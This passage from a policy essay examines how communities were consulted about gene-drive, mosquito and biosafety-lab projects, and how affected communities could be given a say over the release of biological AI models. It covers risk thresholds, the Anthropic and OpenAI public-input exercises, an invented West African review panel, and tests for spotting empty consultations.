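People had the most influence on the design where researchers asked them earliest. The islanders could rule out DNA from other species because nobody had yet spent years building a mouse that contained it. In Boston, the university had a grant and a site before most residents could object, and it kept building after losing in court. These are only a few cases, and Esvelt went to the islands early because he already wanted residents to shape the project. A less willing researcher might ask just as early and then ignore the answers.

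Asking early also has a disadvantage, because there is less to tell people. In 2016, nobody could give the islanders good figures on how the mice would affect owls or ticks. The Boston residents had 2,000 pages of analysis only after the building had been built. The sensible solution is to ask people more than once, as Esvelt's team planned to do.

Although the Boston residents had no veto, they had a law that required an adequate study, courts willing to enforce it, and lawyers. These probably helped them more than two seats on a committee would have. But a court reviewing a safety study decides whether officials examined the risk properly, not whether the neighbours accept it, so the residents had little legal basis for a further challenge once the study was good enough.

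Target Malaria is the clearest test of whether a project with local agreement can survive national politics, and the project did not survive. Researchers might do better to seek wide national support before going to the villages, but it isn't clear that more consultation would have saved this project. Target Malaria had worked in the country since 2012 and had every permit it needed, and the military had taken power in the meantime. Local agreement can make a project fairer to the people living around it, but it can't protect the project from a government that opposes it.

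### What does not transfer to AI models

In each of the four local projects, the danger was likely to begin in a particular place, so there were neighbours to consult. A biological AI model has no equivalent group, because people living next to a data centre that runs it face no more danger from a pathogen designed with the model than people on another continent do.

Refusing a biological AI model would also protect a community less than refusing engineered mice. Nantucket could keep the mice off the island by turning them down, but if it turned down a model, other people could go on using it, and the island would still be exposed to any outbreak that resulted.

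The government of Burkina Faso could seal a building and order every remaining mosquito in it destroyed, but nobody can recall an open model, so people would have to agree or refuse before its release. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still withdraw it, so in that case consultation after release can make a difference.

Biologists can also run a small trial and wait for the results. Target Malaria started with sterile males, which could leave no descendants, and Esvelt's team planned to try its mice on small uninhabited islands first. An AI developer can release a model to a few trusted users first, but this would reveal little about what a determined attacker would do with it.

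Biosafety committees could still deal with some of what AI produces. NIH's draft policy defines novel agents to include organisms made using synthetic biology and AI. If a novel agent had no established safety level, a local committee couldn't approve work with it until NIH set one. But these rules apply to laboratory work. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but it prohibits the computer work only when a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The two community members might therefore vote on whether a scientist can make an AI-designed virus in their city, but they would have had no vote on training or releasing the model that designed it.

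## How could communities be consulted about biological AI?

No developer of a biological AI model appears to have given affected communities a say over its release. The closest examples involve chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how their models should behave, then made modest changes to the models' rules. Consulting people about biological AI is harder because those with the most to lose may have no internet connection and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

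### What people could judge at each stage

Chan and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess a project's capabilities, intended uses, safer alternatives and safeguards before research starts, then keep reviewing them throughout. Community representatives could take part on the same schedule, although they would answer different questions from the specialists:

| Stage | What a community representative can judge | What needs a specialist |
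|---|---|---|
| Choosing the purpose | Which health problems matter most locally | Whether a model could help with them, and whether a safer method would do |
| Collecting data | Whether the community agreed to this use, and what it wants in return | Which data could give the model dangerous abilities |
| Setting risk thresholds | How much risk is acceptable for a given benefit | How to test the model and what the results mean |
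| Release | Who should get access, and on what conditions | Whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker |
| Monitoring | Whether local laboratories can use the model and promised benefits arrive | Which patterns of use look suspicious |
| Responding to an incident | How to warn people, and who should receive compensation | What caused the incident and how to contain it |

A model's purpose is easiest to change at the start. People in a district with Lassa fever might prefer a cheap test that works without electricity to a vaccine that is ten years away, and a developer is unlikely to learn this from scientific papers.

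Representatives could help decide how to apply risk thresholds, even though these look like the most technical item in the table. A threshold is the level of danger at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. Suppose the developer's limit is a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of causing an outbreak, and experts put a new model's risk somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, a range that includes the limit. More tests might narrow the range, but while the uncertainty lasts, someone has to choose whether to act on the high estimate or the middle one, and that choice isn't technical.

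During monitoring, a developer can see who uses its model but not who gave up trying to use it. A representative could report that a regional laboratory abandoned its application after three months, or that a promised test never reached the clinics. Representatives would also have to help plan for incidents. For example, they could choose which radio stations and languages to use for warnings, and agree on when the developer must suspend access.

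### Proposals and mechanisms

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is probably the best starting point, because it covers fields that are merging with biology, including AI. It contains a checklist for civil society groups and the public to use when they hear about risky work. The questions include whether anyone has considered less risky methods, whether there is a system for audits, and who would be liable for unintended harm. People without scientific training can ask these questions about an AI model as well as an experiment.

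The framework is voluntary, however, so nobody has to answer the questions. WHO has been piloting it, and WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* mentions the convergence of AI and biotechnology as background.

Communities could also be consulted through the Convention on Biological Diversity. Campaigners want its members to assess new technology with communities' consent. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) includes AI in this demand and reproduces a list of AI's possible harms, such as the use of traditional knowledge without consent. But a developer couldn't tell from an assessment of a whole technology whom to consult about a particular model.

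Nobody appears to have published a full plan for consulting communities about a biological AI model that sets out who takes part, what they may decide and how the developer must reply. But people have proposed or tried most parts of such a plan in other settings.

The simplest way to consult communities is to add seats for them to an existing review board, although on American biosafety committees, members from the institution can easily outvote those from outside it. The seats would be more useful if community members could call in their own expert and publish a dissent.

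A standing regional panel would review many models over several years, so its members could build up knowledge. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) proposes similar lasting review forums for AI trained on brain data, made up of neuroscientists, clinicians, disabled and neurodivergent people, companies and policymakers. Developers would also involve affected communities in planning, designing and evaluating the models. This is the closest proposal to one for biological AI, although brain data and virus data pose very different dangers.

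Mushkani makes a more detailed proposal for AI that cities use to plan streets and public spaces. Small "deliberative cells" would oversee each system from the framing of the problem through to maintenance, and the city would have to reapprove the system periodically. The cells would also log disagreements so that officials couldn't present a divided community as a united one. A long-serving panel can grow too friendly with developers, so fixed terms would help.

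Assemblies chosen by lot are better suited to broad questions, such as how cautious a risk threshold should be, than to decisions about individual models. An assembly needs weeks of preparation, but its value judgement on a broad question can apply to many model releases.

Consent from communities that provide data has to come before training. It gives those communities leverage because they can withhold their data, but it doesn't protect people who supplied no data and would still suffer in an outbreak. It also does little about sequences already in open databases.

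The cheapest option would be for a company to post a draft of its safety framework, invite public comment and revise it. Governments' experience with AI policy suggests that this can achieve little. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. All three governments explained the issues and asked for comments but did little else to involve the public, and neither the United States nor Colombia documented how officials had responded to the comments.

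Online comment forms also miss many people. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. In low-income countries the share is 27%. A company that relied on a web form would hear mostly from people in cities.

### What public-input exercises in AI have changed

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127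 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements.

The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and each statement then received a score:

*consensus score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2*

If the first group has 900 people and the second has 100, a statement that 95% of the first group and 10% of the second agree with has 86.5% support overall. But its score is only 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095, so it would fall far short of the experiment's cut-off of about 0.72.

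This rule stops a large group from overriding a smaller one, which would be useful in biology. But the software forms groups from voting patterns, regardless of who is at risk. If 20 people from a district with regular outbreaks voted like everyone else on most statements, the software would put them in a larger group, and their objection to one statement would barely change its score.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using Anthropic's. The lists shared about half their ideas, though the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

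The model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. Asking a representative sample for principles therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's views will be representative.

Anthropic changed its product much less. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added one principle based on the exercise to Claude's constitution. The principle tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the constitution was the same as the version published in May 2023. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias.

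OpenAI tried a different method two years later. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave.

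People and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the AI model had learned from data on human preferences and might have agreed with people anyway. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the results, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own. OpenAI acknowledges that people may see a heavily automated process as less legitimate.

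There is less evidence of public consultation in 2026. In the acknowledgements of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but mention no public consultation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in collective alignment but announces no results.

The deepest involvement came from a university project. Mushkani worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal for two years to define what makes a public space inclusive, then used their judgements to adjust a model that generates images. Residents later compared the adjusted model's pictures with the original model's. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference in the other 1,100 comparisons, more than half of the total.

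None of these exercises covered pathogens or whether a company should release a model. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, which probably include its limits on dangerous biology. Both companies' methods would have excluded many of the people most at risk in an outbreak, because Anthropic screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching, more time for discussion, and materials adapted to the local language and culture.

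### An invented example from West Africa

Suppose a European company has built a model that predicts how viruses change, to help scientists design tests and vaccines. It trained the model on two million virus sequences, 60,000 of them from Benin, Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal. It now wants to let anyone download the model.

The company should have asked before training. Since it didn't, it postpones the release for four months and pays an independent organiser, such as a regional university, to set up a panel of 24 people:

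- Twelve residents, chosen by lot from districts where the viruses are common, with equal numbers of women and men.
- Six people chosen by community organisations, to include groups that the lottery might miss.
- Three nurses or community health workers.
- Three scientists from laboratories that supplied sequences.

The four governments send observers and keep their legal powers. All four had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji, so each should have an office the organiser can contact. The organiser could also ask for help from the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, which experts and civil society networks formed after the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak. WHO credits it with helping to organise a conference in Senegal on the Ebola response and with winning commitments from several governments.

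The company pays the organiser $300,000 at the start and gets no refund if the panel opposes the release. Of this, $24,000 pays 24 members $100 a day for ten days. The rest covers travel, childcare, interpreters, open meetings in the districts and an expert adviser whom the panel chooses. The organiser sets the daily rate and pays the members, so that they don't feel they owe the company a favourable answer.

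Panel members hear, in their own languages, what the model is for, whose data it uses, who would have access, what the safety tests did and didn't cover, and who would pay if something went wrong. They don't see the test questions, the model's dangerous outputs or any detail about specific viruses. Two members and the panel's adviser sign a confidentiality agreement, meet the specialists who ran the tests, and tell the other members whether the public summary is fair.

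Specialists also estimate how each way of releasing the model would affect the region. They disagree about the danger, so they give a high and a low estimate:

| Release option | Lives saved per year | Expected deaths per year (high / low estimate) | Net lives per year (high / low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 60 | 45 / 4.5 | +15 / +55.5 |
| Managed access that West African laboratories can get | 50 | 5 / 0.5 | +45 / +49.5 |
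| Managed access that few West African laboratories can get | 10 | 5 / 0.5 | +5 / +9.5 |

The company had compared only the first and third options, and of those two, an open release is better whichever estimate is right. The nurses and laboratory scientists on the panel point out that the company could change its access conditions. If it accepted certificates from a regional body and helped small laboratories apply, managed access would save nearly as many lives as an open release.

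The panel then has to make a value judgement. Choosing managed access over an open release would result in six more deaths a year if the low estimate is right, and 30 fewer if the high estimate is right. The company could also switch from managed access to an open release later, but it could never undo an open release. Most people would probably choose managed access given these figures, though a panel whose members urgently needed a vaccine might reasonably disagree.

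The panel can refuse an open release of this version and set conditions for managed access. It can also delay managed access for up to six months, after which an independent reviewer decides. The delay is limited because scientists elsewhere may need the model for their own vaccines. The panel can't approve a release that regulators or safety specialists have rejected, since a pandemic would mostly kill people outside the region.

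The panel also cannot consent on behalf of the communities whose samples produced the sequences. The company has to ask those communities separately, and it sets aside money to retrain the model without data from any that refuse.

The company must publish a reply to every recommendation within 30 days and before any release, with reasons for each one it rejects. The panel can publish a response. A year later, the members meet again to check how many West African laboratories applied for access, how many got it and how long they waited. The company and the organiser sign a contract covering all of this at the start. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* recommends putting participation rights into contracts, purchasing rules or regulation, so that they don't depend on a developer's goodwill.

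Even this fairly generous process has weaknesses. Twenty-four people can't speak for the roughly 300 million who live in the four countries, and a rival company could release a similar model next month without consulting anyone.

### How to recognise an empty consultation

The main criticism of consultation is that companies will use it to make existing decisions look fair, a form of participation-washing. The worry is reasonable, because a company that organises its own consultation controls the questions and the information, so this can happen even when the company is honest. Anthropic and OpenAI both made real changes after their consultations, but they had decided in advance what people could comment on.

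Four tests would help to tell a serious consultation from an empty one.

The first consideration is timing, because consultation is useful only while it is still practical to change the decision. A company that has already announced a launch date has probably made up its mind. As a safeguard, a company could publish its plan before the consultation begins, along with what would persuade it to change that plan. Outsiders could then compare the plan with the final decision.

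The budget should cover wages, interpreters and independent advice, but it also has to cover acting on the community's answer. In the West African example, a promise to respect a community's refusal could not be kept without money for retraining.

Published reasons take little effort to provide and are easy to check. OpenAI did fairly well at giving them, since it released its data and explained in general terms why it had rejected some proposals. The American and Colombian governments did worse. Reasons should address each recommendation, because a statement that feedback "informed" a decision could be true of almost any decision.

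The last test is whether participants can delay or refuse anything, which neither company's exercise allowed. This power is the hardest to get from a developer, and it matters most when the developer and the community want different things.

A serious consultation may change nothing because people agreed with the plan, so a long record is more informative than a single case. If a developer's consultations were serious and each had a 30% chance of changing the decision, the chance of ten in a row changing nothing would be less than 3% (0.7¹⁰). Developers could keep a public register of what they asked, what people recommended and what happened next. The register would need to record how important each change was, because developers might make trivial changes for show.

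A consultation that gives people no power can still be worth doing. For example, a survey might show that laboratories can't complete an access form, and fixing the form would help them. The developer should call this a survey and not claim that the community agreed.

Demanding a full panel for every model would be unrealistic. A $300,000 consultation for each of the more than 1,100 tools in RAND's survey would cost over $330 million. Many of the tools come from university groups that couldn't pay, so research funders would have to. Limiting the panels to the 13 tools that RAND rated "Red" would cost less than $4 million. But most of those are already open, so a panel could influence only their future versions.
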